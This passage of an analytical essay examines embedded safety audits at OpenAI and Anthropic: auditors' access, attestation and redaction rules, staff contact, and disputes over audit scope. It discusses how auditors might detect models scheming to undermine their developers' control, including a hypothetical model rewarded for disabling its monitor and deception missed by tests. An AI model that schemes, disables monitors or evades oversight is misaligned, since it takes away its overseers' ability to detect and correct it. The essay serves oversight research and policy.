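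The rule helps OpenAI keep unrelated secrets out of the audit. But after the dismissals described earlier, some staff may decide that contacting an auditor is not worth the risk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that employees were now "unclear on where they stand".

OpenAI could let unlisted employees speak to auditors if the auditors tell the Safety and Security Committee, instead of management, that a conversation took place. The auditors would still have to protect any secrets they heard, and an employee's manager would not need to know who had raised a concern.

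According to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, a second rule bars Apollo from publishing information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an *attestation*) or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for two days during training. Apollo then has three possible routes:

1. It asks OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the account, Apollo can publish it.
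2. It looks for independent evidence, such as a two-day gap in the monitor's records. If it finds the gap, it can report the failure without OpenAI's confirmation.
3. If OpenAI declines and Apollo cannot find evidence, Apollo cannot publish the engineer's account. It can say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions.

A formal attestation from the company is better evidence than an engineer's casual remark, because the engineer may have misunderstood what happened. It also makes the company responsible for the answer. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something and the relevant records are outside the audit's scope, it can block publication because it controls both the attestation and access to the records.

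Contracts could prevent this by requiring OpenAI to give auditors the records needed to check any statement about safety that it refuses to attest to, unless it has a specific security reason to withhold them. This would protect OpenAI from false claims without letting it suppress true ones by refusing to attest to them.

### Redactions and internal models

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can therefore report that a monitor failed, but readers may not see the records that prove it. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

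Apollo Research regards the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as essential to the pilot. If an auditor can write "we could not determine whether subversion occurred during internal use, because we did not receive the usage records", the company cannot present an incomplete audit as a clean one.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can see it before release and request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce seems unable to simply publish over an objection, since it lists this among its important restrictions and sends disagreements through the escalation route, although the word "request" suggests that it could refuse. It can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

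Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its auditors will have access to at least one. If they find that OpenAI's tests detect deception in a released model but miss it in a more capable internal one, the committee will receive both results, but the public report can include only the first.

This restriction directly affects the case for embedded auditing, because internal use is one of the main reasons to put auditors inside a company. OpenAI may reasonably want to keep a new model's capabilities and release date secret, but it could do that and still allow a sentence such as "the tests missed some deceptive behaviour in a model we cannot name".

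### The two developers compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's pledge | Embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis | "Employee-like access" for independent evaluators |
| First audit inside the company | METR: one person, three weeks | METR and Redwood Research: three people, six days |
| Access since the pledge | Employee-level access for METR from October | A separate scope for each auditor |
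| Named auditors | METR and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Money and business ties | Policy against shareholdings and financial dependence, but Accenture is a commercial partner | No payment to Transluce; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Amodei proposed four permitted reasons, including commercial sensitivity | Confidential or non-public information; for Apollo, not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
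| Main public result so far | METR's report on AI-assisted research | METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer than OpenAI's arrangements to the access both chief executives promised. OpenAI has named more auditors and given them a wider range of subjects, and Transluce's detailed account makes OpenAI's terms easier to judge. The redaction row compares a proposal with signed agreements, so readers can't tell from it which company would remove more in practice. OpenAI's November pilots had barely begun by early December, so it is too soon to compare findings.

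### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Transluce says its access goes beyond what external evaluators have generally had, but is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI has not yet fully kept Altman's promise.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the auditors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Such messages can reveal a problem before anyone formally reports it.

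Full access to Slack would expose much that has nothing to do with safety, including product plans and private conversations. Charnock and colleagues include messaging channels among the ways auditors could gather information. OpenAI could limit access to the channels used by the teams under audit, and have auditors read them on OpenAI devices without permission to export messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also has a process for auditors to obtain statements about things they learn informally.

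The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI first promised employee-like access. OpenAI and Transluce plan broader and deeper access for their follow-up, which gives OpenAI's answer some support, but so far this is only a plan.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners but concludes that it falls short of Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. He reads this as a retreat, but hopes the pilot will lead to deeper access.

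In early December, the dispute shifted from the announced terms to the access Apollo was receiving. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company intended to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

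Meinke and Chen may be describing different things, Meinke the full scope and Chen the initial access, which OpenAI could widen later. But the access OpenAI had announced for Apollo's first stage included several models, training records, monitoring systems and staff. If Meinke is right, even the first stage is narrower than announced. Nightingale likewise wrote in a memo that OpenAI had offered less than it promised in the announcement, and too little to assess Apollo's claims.

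EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier found the terms below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's announcement is milder but consistent with that report. It describes the project in its title as a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations and mentions "scoped rules of access".

### Which restrictions changed the conclusions

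Apollo Research's assessment concerns four claims that developers need to be able to make. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out these claims. In this context, *subversion* means that a model tries to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors.

| Claim | Evidence an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | The scoring rules and records of what the model did during training |
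| Strong tests do not bring it out | Checkpoints the auditor can query and experiment on |
| Models never attempted it during internal use | Records from across the company |
| Anyone watching would detect the reasoning behind it | Raw reasoning text and access to the monitors |

Access to one part of one model's training could support only part of the first claim. Apollo might find a serious fault, such as a scoring rule that rewarded a model for disabling its monitor, but could not show that the rest of the training was free of such rules. It would also learn almost nothing about internal use.

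A calculation shows how much evidence the third claim needs. Suppose auditors check n randomly chosen sessions from internal use and find no subversion. If p is the share of all sessions that contain it, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 10,000 sessions is clean, p could still be as high as 0.03%, which would be about 300 attempts if the developer runs a million sessions. The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every attempt and that the sample is drawn from all internal use. If the developer supplies records from only one team, the auditors can't conclude anything about the other teams from even a large clean sample.

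No realistic audit could therefore prove that subversion never occurred. An auditor with broad access could make a narrower claim, such as "we found no attempts in a random sample of 10,000 sessions, and our reviewers caught 95% of the attempts we planted". This would be much more informative than a general assurance, but the auditor would need permission to choose the sample and plant test cases.

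Restrictions on staff contact may also change an audit's conclusions, though their effect is harder to see. Auditors know when a request for documents is refused, but if an engineer never mentions a workaround, they will not know they missed it and cannot list it among the limits of their report. For that reason, giving unlisted employees a private way to contact the auditors would probably add more to an audit than access to another checkpoint.

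The ban on publishing results from internal models limits what the public can conclude, but the auditors and the committee can still use the evidence. Redaction has a similar effect. Both restrictions matter little if the audit is meant to help OpenAI repair its systems, but they matter much more if OpenAI wants to cite the audit as proof that those systems are safe.

Most of the security terms do little harm to an audit by comparison. Requiring auditors to work on site, use company devices and pass screening need not change their findings, as long as the teams under assessment cannot read the auditors' notes and OpenAI does not reject people for their opinions. Constantin reports that OpenAI's September principles allow a short period for repairs before publication. This delays a finding but does not change it.

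OpenAI could therefore widen Apollo's scope while keeping almost all of these protections. Each additional training run or set of monitoring records that the team opens adds some risk, but the team already works on OpenAI's machines under rules on secrecy and later employment, and the material would not have to leave the building. Without it, the six auditors may spend four months on claims they cannot assess.
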